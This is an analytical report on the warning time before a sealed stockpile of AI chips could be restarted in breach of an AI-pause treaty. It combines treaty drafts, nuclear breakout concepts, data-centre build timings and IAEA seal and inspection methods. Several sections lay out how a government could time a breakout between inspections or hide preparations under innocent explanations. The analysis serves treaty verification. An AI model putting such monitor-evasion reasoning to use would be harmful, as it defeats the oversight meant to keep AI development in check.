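# Warning time before a sealed stockpile of AI chips runs again

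## Sealed stockpiles, breakout time and warning time

A sealed stockpile of AI chips is a declared store of switched-off chips, monitored with seals, cameras or inspectors. No country keeps one today. If governments agreed to halt or limit AI development and then had more chips than the agreement let them use, they could destroy the surplus or store it. Storage keeps the chips available for later use, including by a government that decides to break the agreement.

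Warning time is the number of days other governments would have between recognising such a breach and its success. Nobody appears to have published an estimate of it for stored chips. An estimate would have to take its concepts from arms control and most of its numbers from data-centre engineering.

AI chips, or AI accelerators, are processors specialised for training and running AI models. Training means repeatedly adjusting a model's internal numbers until its outputs fit a large body of data. The work consists mostly of multiplications, and accelerators can do very many of them at once. Computing power is usually measured against the H100, a data-centre chip from the American company Nvidia that performs at most 989 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision. One H100-equivalent is that much computing power, whatever chip supplies it. Developers of the most advanced models link thousands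 of accelerators or more through a fast network so that the chips can work on one model together.

### Why an agreement would leave chips idle

Treaty drafters focus on chips because chips are expensive, specialised and countable, while algorithms and data are easy to copy. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) contains a detailed draft treaty. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose researchers expect AI far beyond human ability to cause human extinction if developers build it with anything like present methods. Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval from inspectors of both countries.

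The draft would let owners keep running existing models under supervision, which Scher and colleagues regard as a reason for countries to join. But if inspectors cannot get enough assurance about what a set of chips is doing, the owner must switch the chips off, and inspectors or another approved method must keep confirming that they are off. This could affect many chips early on. Scher and colleagues think that today's remote monitoring probably has security holes, so chips would need either permanent on-site inspectors or a shutdown until better technology matures. They estimate that robust on-chip controls will take two to five more years to develop.

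The other route is surplus, since chips that a company bought for frontier training may have no permitted use once such training is illegal. Under the draft, broken, defective and surplus chips count as functional until the coalition's technical body certifies their destruction, and nobody may salvage parts from them without that body's permission. A surplus chip therefore remains inventoried and monitored for as long as it exists.

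Some plans for slowing AI would keep chips running instead of stockpiling them. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose moving chips from capabilities research to other work. In their example, capabilities research falls from 66% to 20% of a company's computing, and serving customers takes up 51%. This avoids leaving hardware idle, but it also keeps every chip powered, cooled and networked, so a company that reversed the change would have almost nothing to restart.

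### Storage and transfer rules

The MIRI draft covers any cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents, about $500,000 worth of chips in 2025. Within 120 days of the agreement's entry into force, each country has to locate and inventory all such clusters and bring them into declared facilities. Large data centres may stay in place and remain privately owned. Owners of smaller clusters may have to move their chips to a bigger site and use them remotely. Each country also files a register of locations, types, quantities and, where available, serial numbers, and updates it at least every 90 days.

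Anyone who wants to move chips must give at least 14 days' notice, wait for the technical body's approval and let inspectors watch. Emergency moves for safety or security are an exception, but still require notice as soon as practicable. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a related text on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has the same periods but a weaker transfer rule, which requires only that the inspecting agency have the chance to observe.

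The 14-day notice rule ensures that every lawful movement of chips leaves a record. If a lorry loaded with chips leaves a declared site without notice, other governments do not have to debate what the journey was for. But the rule does not add 14 days of warning in the cases that matter most, because a government intent on a breach is unlikely to file the notice. The rule also covers only chips, although the draft defines AI hardware to include networking equipment, power supplies and cooling equipment. Those parts can be moved without notice, and for some forms of storage they are what the owner would need to run the chips again.

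Neither text specifies how idle chips must be stored, except that they must be off. Storage conditions determine how much work it takes to get a cluster running once the seal is broken. In-place storage leaves the chips in their racks with power, cooling and network still installed. Stripped storage also leaves the chips in their racks but removes network parts, cooling parts or power feeds, which the owner has to replace before the chips can run together. Warehouse storage moves the chips out of the data centre to a building that cannot run them, so the owner also needs a working data centre to restart them.

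As written, the MIRI draft would mostly lead to in-place storage at large sites, because its power-off clause requires nothing more and its consolidation rules let large data centres keep their chips. In-place storage is the cheapest arrangement for owners, who can resume permitted work quickly if the rules change. It also lets forbidden work restart soonest. Negotiators would have to require stripping or removal in the agreement to get a longer delay.

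### Breakout time in nuclear monitoring

Arms controllers have faced a similar problem with uranium. A country may hold nuclear material for peaceful purposes, but its neighbours worry about how quickly it could turn that material into a bomb. Nuclear breakout time is the time a country would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one weapon, not including the time needed to build the weapon itself. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) explain in *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* that inspectors can calculate breakout time from the country's uranium stock and enrichment plants, and can set the frequency of their visits accordingly.

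The 2015 agreement between Iran and six world powers limited Iran's uranium and its centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. The limits were designed to keep Iran's breakout time, the time it would need to produce enough material for a bomb, at a year or more. This was meant to give others enough time to notice a breach and respond.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear sites around the world, follows the same logic in its timeliness goals. These state how soon inspectors should be able to detect that material has gone missing, and they require more frequent checks on material that is closer to use in a weapon. The traditional goal is one month for fresh plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which a country could quickly turn into weapon parts. It is three months for the same materials in spent fuel, which have to be chemically separated first,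 and a year for low-enriched uranium, which needs further enrichment.

This reasoning is somewhat hard to apply to AI. Scher and colleagues define breakout time as the time between a group's first attempt to create a superintelligence and its success. Estimating that time requires knowing what it takes to create a superintelligence, which nobody knows. This is Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse's main objection to copying nuclear inspection schedules. They argue that there is no mature science for predicting improvements in AI and that the relation between training computation and performance is poorly understood.

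A proposal from September 2026 would set the limits of an AI pause so that a skilled and well-funded team would need at least two to three years to get from permitted AI to gravely dangerous AI. The margin is long in case the estimate is wrong. If the estimate is three years and the true figure is one, slow institutions still have time to react, whereas an estimate of one year might turn out to be four months. Regulators could lengthen the interval by deleting the most capable models or by cutting the number of chips that any one party may hold.

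The two-to-three-year figure covers the whole route from existing models to ones with dangerous capabilities, including research, and does not include an estimate of how fast stored chips could return to service. For stored chips, it is more useful to define breakout narrowly, as an attempt to reach a forbidden amount of AI computation before others can stop it. An amount of computation is a physical quantity, like kilograms of enriched uranium, and an analyst can calculate how long a given number of chips would need to perform it. The amount that counts as dangerous has to be determined separately, and may fall over time.

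### Open and covert breakout

A government can attempt a breakout openly or covertly. In an open breakout, it expels the inspectors or cuts the seals in front of them, and relies on speed. Others know at once or soon after, and the outcome depends on whether they can act before the computation is finished. In a covert breakout, the government hides what it is doing for as long as it can, and others may find out late or never.

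Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their methods for detecting covert violations do not prevent overt ones, for which they rely on export controls, sanctions and, as a last resort, action to disrupt the project. Better cameras at a storage site help against secret removal of chips, but they add no warning time if a government is willing to remove the chips openly.

A government with a declared stockpile seems more likely to prepare in secret and then restart openly than to do both in secret or both openly. Inspectors know where the chips are, so running them in secret would be hard, but many of the preparations take place elsewhere and look ordinary. Most of the uncertainty about warning time comes from this secret preparation.

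### The timeline

Six quantities, all measured in days, are enough to describe the problem. Day 0 is the day of the first forbidden act, which for stored chips is breaking a seal.

| Symbol | Name | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| P | Preparation time | Days of preparation before day 0 |
| S | Restart time | Days from day 0 until the chips run together at the stated scale |
| T | Run time | Days the running chips need to complete the forbidden computation |
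| D | Recognition day | The day on which others conclude that a breakout is coming or under way; negative if before day 0 |
| W | Warning time | Days left once others have recognised the breakout |
| R | Response time | Days others need, after recognition, to decide and to stop the breakout |

Preparation begins on day −P. The owner breaks the first seal on day 0, has the chips running together on day S, and completes the computation on day S + T. Breakout time is therefore S + T. If others recognise the breakout on day D, the time they have left is

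W = S + T − D

and they can stop the breakout if this is at least as long as the time they need. The margin is W − R. A positive margin means that they have days to spare, a negative one that they act too late.

The last day on which recognition still helps is S + T − R, since the margin is zero or more when D is no later than that. If R is longer than the breakout time, that day falls before day 0, so others have to recognise the breakout while every seal is still intact.

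D is the day on which analysts conclude that a breakout is coming, so it depends on their judgement as well as on sensors. A satellite may photograph new equipment two months before the restart, but analysts may take three months to agree on what it is for. However good the intelligence, warning time cannot exceed P + S + T, because there is nothing to see before preparations begin on day −P.

The formula treats the computation as worthless until the last day, but a model that has had most of its training may already be nearly as capable as the finished one, in which case W is too high. The formula also assumes that the restart and the run go to plan. Large clusters tend to have faults, especially when they are new or have long been idle, and the resulting delays would make W too low. It is unclear which effect is larger.

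### Run time

Of the quantities in the formula, T is the easiest to calculate. It is the number of operations in the forbidden computation divided by the number the cluster completes each day. A cluster never reaches its chips' peak speed, because chips wait for data and for each other, so the calculation needs a utilisation rate, here 40%. For 10²⁶ operations on 100,000 H100s:

T = 10²⁶ ÷ (100,000 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.4) ≈ 2.5 million seconds ≈ 29 days

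A million H100s would take about 3 days. The next table gives the same calculation for other sizes (own calculation, 40% utilisation throughout).

| Operations | 10,000 H100s | 100,000 H100s | 1,000,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 3 days | 7 hours | 42 minutes |
| 10²⁵ | 29 days | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 10²⁶ | 293 days | 29 days | 3 days |

The first row is the size limit above which the MIRI draft bans training runs. A cluster of 100,000 chips would pass that limit within a working day. If the aim is to stop anyone from crossing it, the run itself adds so little delay that nearly all of it has to come from restarting the chips.

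The bottom row is closer to current frontier practice. Kaplan (2026), the chief science officer of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, disclosed in December 2026 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train. According to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong forum thread, the company clarified that this includes the training that follows a model's first and longest phase. BackslashN considered the disclosure very bad news for agreements that depend on verifying computation. Vladimir Nesov replied in the thread that "most" leaves room for the strongest models to have used more, and that the implications depend on how much computation the dangerous capabilities require. That seems right, but it does not justify assuming that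 a breakout would need a long run time. Judging by these models, 10²⁶ operations is a reasonable size for a serious breakout, and may be on the high side.

There are other reasons to think the run could take less than 29 days. Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles an H100's peak speed, and 50% utilisation, which they call realistic but optimistic. With those values, the run would take about 12 days. They also cite a historical trend in which the computation needed for a given level of capability falls threefold each year. If that continued for two years, a run reaching the same capability on the same chips would take a little over 3 days instead of 29. Their draft restricts research on algorithms partly for this reason. Without such restrictions, a stockpile's warning time would shrink even if the chips stayed sealed.

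### One case with numbers

Suppose a government takes 30 days to restart 100,000 H100-equivalents and then runs them for 29 days, for a breakout time of 59 days. Suppose also that other governments need 90 days to decide on a response and carry it out. The 30 and 90 days are illustrative. The table compares other governments recognizing the breakout 60 days before the first seal is broken with their recognizing it the day after.

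| | Recognition on day −60 | Recognition on day 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout time, S + T | 59 days | 59 days |
| Warning time, W | 119 days | 58 days |
| Response time, R | 90 days | 90 days |
| Margin, W − R | 29 days to spare | 32 days short |

In the late case, the inspectors notice the broken seal almost immediately and their governments believe them, but they are still a month too slow. The last useful day for recognition is 59 − 90, or day −31. Better seals can't help, because a seal can only show tampering after someone breaks it.

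Periodic checks give less warning. The MIRI draft requires an updated register every 90 days, so a government could begin and finish the 59-day breakout between two updates. The draft also requires continuous verification that idle chips are off. A negotiator could still compare every inspection interval in an agreement with the breakout time, as the IAEA does for uranium in its timeliness goals.

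A bigger stockpile narrows the margin further. With a million chips and the same restart time, T falls to 3 days and breakout time to 33 days. Recognition 60 days before the restart begins would leave only 3 days to spare, and recognition on day 1 would come 58 days too late. Restarting ten times as many chips would probably take longer than 30 days, since more chips mean more work. Still, once run time is down to a few days, warning time depends almost entirely on how long the restart takes and what others see before it.

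### Which preparations give warning

In the 59-day case, others need to recognise the breakout at least 31 days before day 0. A preparation shorter than 31 days therefore cannot give them enough warning, even if they recognise it on the first day. A longer one might, but only if they recognise it early enough.

An owner can shorten restart time by doing some of the work during preparation. Suppose that obtaining and fitting equipment takes 20 of the 30 restart days (the 20 is again illustrative). If the owner does this work a year earlier, as part of a legal data-centre project, restart time drops to 10 days. Recognition on day 1 then leaves 38 days of warning, a shortfall of 52 days, and the last useful day for recognition moves from day −31 to day −51. Other governments may have watched every delivery and correctly concluded that the owner was building a data centre.

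A preparation gives early warning only if the owner cannot finish it beforehand under an innocent explanation. Equipment that keeps for years and has many lawful uses gives little warning, because the owner can buy it long in advance and the purchase doesn't indicate when, or whether, a restart will follow. Work that has to happen shortly before the restart gives better warning, even when it looks innocent, because its timing helps indicate when the restart will come. Preparations that make sense only at a site where the chips are supposed to stay off also give better warning.

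An agreement can make a signal clearer by removing innocent explanations for it. For example, if owners of a stripped site had to declare any replacement network parts they held, an undeclared stock found by inspectors would be much harder to explain than an ordinary purchase.

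## How long stored accelerators take to run again

An owner who left 100,000 chips in working racks could probably have them running together again one to four weeks after breaking the seals. Chips stored in a warehouse would take about three to ten weeks if a powered building is ready, and months or years longer if not. These estimates are rough because nobody seems to have published timings for restarting a large AI cluster after long storage. The closest measurements come from new clusters and from bitcoin mining machines moved between countries.

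### xAI's Memphis cluster

In 2024 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, installed about 100,000 H100s in a former Electrolux factory in Memphis, Tennessee. Musk announced in early September that the cluster, called Colossus, was online and that the work had taken 122 days (Fortune, 2024). NVIDIA (2024), which supplied the chips and the network, gave the same figure and said systems of this size usually take many months to years. It also said training began 19 days after the first rack reached the floor.

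The 122 days before the announcement began in early May, but Fortune reported that xAI did not choose the Memphis site until June. The count may include planning and ordering, in which case the work on site took about three months. Training can begin on part of a cluster while crews install the rest, so the 19-day figure is better evidence for the first racks than for all 100,000 chips. At OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, the first chips arrived in June 2025 and an estimated 100,000 of Nvidia's newer GB200 chips were running by December, according to *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026). Deliveries and construction may have determined how long that took.

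xAI began training long before it had enough grid power. Tom's Hardware cited an estimate by the analyst Dylan Patel that 100,000 chips need about 155 megawatts (MW). An existing substation supplied 8 MW, and the other 142 MW of xAI's first allocation had to wait for a new substation, according to MLGW (2025), the city's utility. In January 2025 the utility was still working on that supply, Fortune (2025) reported. The connection came on 1 May 2025, as the Greater Memphis Chamber's *Temporary Natural Gas Turbines Being Demobilized and Removed Over Next Two Months* (2025) records, about eleven months after xAI chose the site.

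Gas turbines on trailers supplied the rest of the power. Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House energy committee, wrote to Musk that at least 16 turbines with a combined capacity of 105 MW were at the site by 12 June 2024. That date looks early, since Pallone (2026) also says construction started in June. Together with the 8 MW from the grid, the turbines could have run about 73,000 chips at Patel's figure for power per chip (own calculation). Either xAI soon added more capacity, or the whole cluster was not yet running at full load when Musk announced it.

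The factory already had large water and gas mains, and xAI paid for a bigger connection to the gas main. xAI cooled the cluster with liquid and installed Tesla batteries to absorb surges in its power draw. Buntz (2025), in *Musk’s xAI launches Grok 3*, also mentions start-up faults, including bad cables and mismatched firmware, the low-level software built into servers and other equipment.

xAI's Memphis data center was probably set up at close to the fastest speed anyone could manage from an empty building. xAI had new hardware and help from its main supplier. A government breaking an agreement might have neither, but it could ignore permits and spend years preparing a site beforehand.

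### The steps of a restart

The durations below are own estimates for 100,000 H100s at one site, with trained staff and all parts in hand.

| Step | What it needs | Days | Can overlap with | Possible before day 0? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal from custody | Cutting seals, undoing locks; loading gear at a warehouse | 1–2 from racks, 2–5 from a warehouse | Very little | No |
| Transport | Lorries and lifting gear | About 7, warehouse only | Racking | Only hiring the lorries |
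| Inspection and replacement of failed parts | Technicians, test software, spares | 2–7 | Firmware and software | Only buying the spares |
| Racking | Floor space, lifts, crews | 14–30, warehouse only | Transport, cabling | Only preparing the floor |
| Power | Supply, transformers, feeds | 1–4 to switch on, 7–21 to refit | Cooling, cabling | Yes, at another site |
| Cooling | Pumps, pipes, coolant | 1–4 to switch on, 7–21 to refit | Power, cabling | Yes, at another site |
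| Network cabling | Switches, cables, transceivers | 10–30 to refit, 3–10 if crews laid the cables earlier | Power, cooling, racking | Partly, at another site |
| Firmware and software | Matching versions, training code | 1–5 | Inspection | Yes, apart from loading it |
| Burn-in testing | Full power and cooling | 2–7 | Racking of later batches | No |
| First large job | Everything above | 1–10 | Nothing | Only small rehearsals |

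An H100 server usually holds eight chips, so the cluster has 12,500 servers. These fill about 1,560 racks at eight servers each, or 130 lorry loads at twelve racks each. Twenty lorries making one trip a day would deliver them in a week. Crews placing 100 racks a day would take about 16 days, but they can start when the first lorry arrives, so most of the transport time overlaps with their work.

Inspection means powering up each server, running diagnostics and replacing whatever has failed. Years in storage may have aged the chips and caused more failures. An owner in a hurry can start without the worst cases, though. With 5% of the chips missing, a 29-day run takes about 30.5 days, which is a shorter delay than holding up the whole cluster for two days to repair them.

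Restoring power and cooling takes days if the equipment is still in place, because operators switch on large loads in stages and check the cooling loops for leaks. At a new site, getting power can take most of a year if the owner waits for the grid, as in Memphis, but turbines are much quicker. At Colossus 2, xAI's second site near Memphis, the number of turbines rose from 27 to 57 between 24 March and 9 May 2026, according to Pallone. The 60 turbines there by June could generate at least 1,445 MW, or about 24 MW each. Seven turbines of that size would power 100,000 H100s and, at that spring's pace, would arrive in about 11 days, not counting the time to find and buy them (own calculation). A million H100s would need about 1,550 MW, slightly more than all 60 can supply.

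Network cabling is the most laborious part of a refit. The Memphis network has three tiers of switches. At full bandwidth, such a network needs roughly one link per chip in each tier, or about 300,000 links in total. If running, plugging in and checking a link takes five minutes, the job takes 25,000 working hours, which is ten days for 250 people on ten-hour shifts or a month for 80 people. If the owner has not stocked switches and transceivers, the plugs that turn electrical signals into light, a shortage of either could delay the work by months.

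The owner can do nearly all the software work in advance. Engineers could test firmware and short pieces of training code on clusters too small for the MIRI draft to cover, but these tests would miss faults that appear only on large clusters.

Burn-in testing runs the hardware at full load for a few days so that weak parts fail before the real work starts. The owner can shorten the test and accept more crashes later. In the first large job, engineers usually increase the number of chips in stages, because one slow chip or bad link can make thousands of others wait. The time this scaling up takes is the hardest to estimate, since it depends heavily on who does it.

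### Schedules for the three forms of storage

Restart time is the length of the critical path, the longest chain of steps that must be done in order. The next table adds up the steps on this path for each form of storage, using our own estimates in days. For warehouse storage, we assume a powered and cooled building with most of the cables already laid.

| Step on the critical path | In-place | Stripped | Warehouse |
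|---|---|---|---|
| Removal from custody | 1–2 | 1–2 | 2–5 |
| Switching on power and cooling | 1–4 | Part of the refit | Ready |
| Refitting missing parts | None | 10–30 | None |
| Racking | None | None | 14–30 |
| Connecting the last racks | None | None | 3–10 |
| Inspection and replacement | 2–7 | 2–7 | 2–7 |
| Burn-in testing | 2–7 | 2–7 | 2–7 |
| First large job | 1–10 | 1–10 | 1–10 |
| **Restart time, S** | **7–30** | **16–56** | **24–69** |

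The upper figures assume that every step goes slowly, which is unlikely unless the delays share a cause, such as a lack of skilled staff. The 30 days in the earlier example of a 59-day breakout therefore represent a slow restart from in-place storage. The lowest figure for a warehouse restart, 24 days, would require a very well-rehearsed operation. It is only five days longer than xAI needed to begin training in Memphis, and xAI may have started with part of its cluster.

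When accelerators are stored in place, checks and tests take up nearly all of the restart time, and the owner decides how thorough they are. An agreement can do little to lengthen them.

Removing parts from stored accelerators adds refitting work, and the amount depends on which parts inspectors remove. If they remove only power feeds or cooling parts, the refit takes 7–21 days and the restart takes 13–47 days. If they remove network parts, the restart takes 16–56 days. Removing all three would add little more, because separate crews can refit them at the same time. Negotiators who want a longer delay would do better to have inspectors remove all of whichever part takes longest to refit.

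S is the time until the whole cluster runs, but the owner can start training on part of it sooner. If half the chips start training 20 days before the rest, they do as much work in that time as the full cluster does in 10 days, so the breakout would take up to 10 days less than the sum of S and T. Starting early saves the most time with warehouse storage, where racks come into service over several weeks.

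### Chips without a powered building

How soon warehoused chips can run again depends heavily on the building they go into, and in 2026 even very rich companies were short of buildings with power. Amazon expected to receive about $5 billion of Nvidia's GB300 racks in August and another $3 billion each month after that. *Amazon’s $5 billion Nvidia AI servers sit idle in warehouses* (Sunil, 2026), which draws on reporting by Business Insider, says that some of Amazon's American sites had floor space for the racks but not enough electricity, so finished racks went into intermediate warehouses. At least one Amazon team had no clear forecast of how its racks would get into data centres.

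This was partly a choice, because Amazon used to take ownership of racks only on delivery to a data centre and began taking them earlier to secure supply. A spokesperson called the storage "best business practice", according to TechSpot's *"Dark GPUs" at Amazon show the limits of the AI buildout* (2026). Microsoft had the same problem a year earlier. According to TechRadar, its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said on a podcast that it had chips in inventory "that I can't plug in" because it lacked "warm shells", data-centre buildings ready for hardware.

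Some chips sit idle for reasons other than a lack of power. About 700,000 of Nvidia's H20 chips, a model designed to meet American export rules, had no buyers after Beijing told Chinese companies to stop buying them, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia's H20 AI chips for China stuck in limbo after Beijing ban*. Thousands of those were still bare dies at a packaging company, and dies must be packaged and built into servers before they can run. In November 2026, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* reported a sudden oversupply. The Amazon and Microsoft cases are the relevant ones here because both companies wanted to use their chips and had the money and staff to do it.

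Constructing a new building takes far longer than any other step. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a data centre takes about 24 months from project approval to running chips in the United States and 22 in the United Arab Emirates. In most of the other countries they studied, it takes two to three years. These estimates are averages for commercial projects and are highly uncertain. A determined owner with a suitable empty factory can be much faster, as happened in Memphis.

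However, an agreement that moves chips into warehouses also creates warm shells, because the emptied halls keep their grid connections and cooling plant unless somebody removes them. An owner could also switch off servers doing permitted work and give their power to the stored chips. Either way, the owner avoids the long construction period, and the restart takes 24–69 days. For warehouse storage to add months, the agreement would have to cover the empty halls too, for example by requiring owners to dismantle the power equipment or put the halls to another use.

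### Bitcoin miners leaving China

In May 2021 China began a crackdown on bitcoin mining, in which specialised machines make enormous numbers of guesses to add transactions to the currency's ledger and earn new coins. Many owners had to switch off their machines and find somewhere else to run them. The network's computing power fell 53% in 50 days, from 180.66 million terahashes (trillions of guesses) per second on 13 May to 84.79 million on 2 July, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bitcoin Hashrate Rebounds After China's Mining Operations Were Shut Down*.

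The Block's *Bitcoin, Ethereum hash rates start recovering as Chinese miners redeploy overseas* (2021) reported that at least one Chinese company was running machines abroad by late July. The network had regained its old level by early December, about five months after the low, according to Fortune (2021). This was faster than some in the industry had expected. Dave Perrill, head of the hosting company Compute North, had predicted a recovery in the second or third quarter of 2022.

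Some of the recovery happened inside China. The country's reported share of mining was 34.3% in June 2021, zero in July and August, and 22.3% in September, according to CoinDesk's *China Can’t Seem to Stop Bitcoin Mining* (2022). Cambridge Judge Business School's *Bitcoin mining* (2022), which presents the underlying data, attributes the return to covert mining. Such a large jump in one month suggests that many machines had never left China, and that some may have kept running while their owners hid the machines' location. The five months therefore include relocation, covert restarts and probably new machines.

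A shortage of places with spare electricity was probably the main limit on the recovery, though the published figures do not separate this from shipping or customs delays. Mining machines need little besides electricity and a modest internet connection. Each one repeats a fixed calculation independently of the others, so an owner can put a few hundred in a shed and start earning at once. Accelerators training one model depend on one another and on a fast network, so the same number would be harder to restart.

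The miners, however, were private companies looking for sites in foreign countries at short notice. A government that moves its own chips to a building it has prepared at home avoids most of those difficulties. The mining case is closer to storing chips in a warehouse with no building ready to run them in, and it suggests that owners in that position need months.

### Preparation and restart together

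Before day 0, an owner can finish most of the work that can take months, so it counts as preparation time, P. The next table gives P and S in days, using the schedules' estimates for S.

| Storage | P | S | Basis for P |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-place | 0–30 | 7–30 | Estimate: spares, software, staff |
| Stripped | 30–180 | 16–56 | Estimate: obtaining the missing parts |
| Warehouse, powered hall available | 0–30 | 24–69 | Estimate: clearing and checking the hall |
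| Warehouse, empty factory with utilities | Up to about 103 | 24–69 | Reported: Memphis, 122 days less the 19 from first rack to training |
| Warehouse, new data centre | About 600–700 | 24–69 | Calculated from the 22- and 24-month averages, less S |

The range for stripped storage is the least reliable, because delivery times for the parts vary with the market and an owner may already have them. An owner can also leave the preparation until after day 0, in which case the preparation time adds to S. At Memphis speed, restarting chips stored in a warehouse would take about four months after the seals are broken if the owner has only an empty factory to start from, and about two years if the owner needs a new data centre.

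If the building and parts are ready and the run takes 29 days, breakout time is 36–59 days for in-place storage, 45–85 days for stripped storage and 53–98 days for warehouse storage. If other governments need 90 days to respond, an illustrative figure, only the slowest warehouse restarts would give them enough time if they started responding when a seal was broken.

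## Seals, cameras and inspectors at the storage site

A seal shows that someone has opened a container, door or switch, but does not stop them. The IAEA's *Safeguards Techniques and Equipment*, a handbook of the agency's inspection tools, states that the agency's seals do not provide physical protection and were not designed to. An owner with wire cutters can get through one in seconds. How much warning a seal gives depends on how soon someone outside the country learns that it was cut.

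A sealing system consists of an enclosure, a wire or cable that holds it shut, and the seal itself. Inspectors have to examine all three, since someone could cut through the back of the box and leave the seal intact. Chips stored in racks are awkward to enclose this way. If the power and network are live, an owner can start a server without opening the rack door, so door seals alone would not reveal the simplest kind of restart. Inspectors would also have to seal the circuit breakers that feed the racks, or put meters on the cables. In a warehouse, sealed crates and doors are probably enough, because the chips cannot run there.

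Tamper-proof server enclosures may be available later, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists them among the hardware that engineers still need to design and manufacture.

### How soon each method reveals access

Passive seals have no power supply, so tampering goes undetected until someone inspects them. The IAEA has used a copper and brass version since the 1960s. An inspector closes a cap over the ends of a wire loop, removes the seal at a later visit and takes it to Vienna, where staff compare the scratches inside the cap with earlier images. The inspector can see a cut wire on site, but the comparison is meant to catch a seal that someone has replaced with a copy, and the journey to Vienna adds to the delay in detecting one. A newer passive seal, which inspectors can check on site, is gradually replacing the old one.

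Electronic seals send pulses of light around a loop of optical fibre, about eight times a second in the model the handbook describes. The seal records when each opening happened and how long it lasted, and inspectors can read it from abroad. The loop can be more than a kilometre long, and up to 32 seals can share a connection. With one seal per rack, the 1,560 racks of a 100,000-chip cluster would need 49 connections (own calculation). IAEA headquarters collects status data from its remote equipment every night, so news of an opened seal would arrive within about a day.

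Cameras cover an area instead of a single item, and newer ones can take a picture every second. Laser curtains, which detect anyone entering a defined space, can replace individual seals on stored containers. By the end of 2024, the IAEA had laser curtains at five facilities in four countries. One curtain across an aisle might replace dozens of rack seals, though the breakers would still need their own seals.

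Monitoring the gates works well for warehouses, because moving 100,000 chips takes about 130 lorry loads, which would be hard to disguise as ordinary traffic. Gate monitoring is nearly useless when the chips are stored in place, since nothing has to leave the building before they run again.

Inspectors can also count the chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes that they do this at data centres and install cameras, mainly to make sure that declared chips stay put. Governments could start immediately, without new technology. A full count of 12,500 servers at five minutes each would take ten inspectors about 13 days, but checking a random sample is much quicker. If 5% of the servers were missing or fake, a sample of 59 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. One inspector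 could check that many in about five hours. Detecting a 1% shortfall, or 1,000 chips, with the same probability would take a sample of 299 servers (own calculations).

The next table compares the methods. The delays and causes are own estimates, based on the IAEA's descriptions where its handbook covers the equipment.

| Method | When others can know | Ordinary causes of false alarm |
|---|---|---|
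| Metal cap seal | Next visit, plus laboratory time for a suspected copy | Snagged or corroded wire |
| Passive seal checked on site | Next visit | Accidental damage, faulty reader |
| Electronic seal with remote reporting | Within a day | Flat battery, damaged fibre, lost connection |
| Camera with remote reporting | Within a day or so, once someone reviews the images | Lost light or power, blocked view, permitted repairs |
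| Gate monitoring | Minutes to a day | Deliveries and removal of other heavy equipment |
| Item count | Next visit | Clerical errors, unrecorded replacement of failed parts |
| Resident inspectors | Hours | Misunderstandings, rooms closed for safety reasons |

False alarms should be uncommon at any one device. The IAEA reported in 2025 that its cameras, electronic seals and other unattended systems had exceeded 99.9% availability, measured by failures per use. For illustration, if one in a thousand rack seals failed each month, a site with 1,560 of them would have one or two false alarms a month. Inspectors could probably tell these from a breakout, because an owner restarting a whole cluster would have to open either hundreds of rack seals within days or the seals on the main breakers.

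A power cut or a broken data link is harder to interpret because it can stop every device from reporting at once, and an owner could cause the same outage deliberately by cutting the cable. One IAEA camera system has about 48 hours of backup power. A resident inspector can check the site in person, which is a good reason to keep a few inspectors there even if it already has electronic seals.

### Inspection intervals

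If inspectors visit every I days and a breach happens at a random moment, they find it I/2 days later on average. If it happens just after a visit, they find it I days later. An owner who knows the schedule will time the breach for just after a visit, so I days is the safer figure to plan with.

The table applies this to 100,000 H100-equivalents stored in place, using the breakout time of 36–59 days calculated earlier for a run of 10²⁶ operations. We calculated the figures, in days, assuming that other governments recognise the breakout as soon as the inspectors find the broken seal.

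| | 90-day visits | 14-day visits | Same-day remote reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average delay | 45 | 7 | Less than 1 |
| Longest delay | 90 | 14 | 1 |
| Warning time after average delay | −9 to 14 | 29 to 52 | About 35 to 58 |
| Warning time after longest delay | −54 to −31 | 22 to 45 | 35 to 58 |

A negative figure means the computation ends before the inspectors arrive. With inspections every 90 days, a 36-day breakout that starts at a random time has a 60% chance of finishing before the next inspection, and a 59-day breakout has a 34% chance. If the owner starts right after an inspection, both are certain to finish before the next one.

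Unannounced visits make it harder for the owner to time a breakout between inspections. If inspectors come as often as before but at random, with a 1-in-90 chance of arriving on any given day, the chance that none arrives during the breakout is 67% for the 36-day case and 52% for the 59-day case. The owner is still more likely than not to avoid a visit in both cases. If visits come every 14 days on average, the chances fall to 7% and 1%.

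Replacing 90-day visits with 14-day visits brings the latest discovery forward by 76 days. Same-day reporting brings it forward by only another 13, but those days can matter because the response can succeed only if the interval between visits or reports is no longer than S + T − R. With an illustrative response time of 30 days, visits can be at most 6 days apart for the fastest in-place restart and 29 days apart for the slowest. With a response time of 90 days, no interval is short enough.

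### North Korea, 2002–2003

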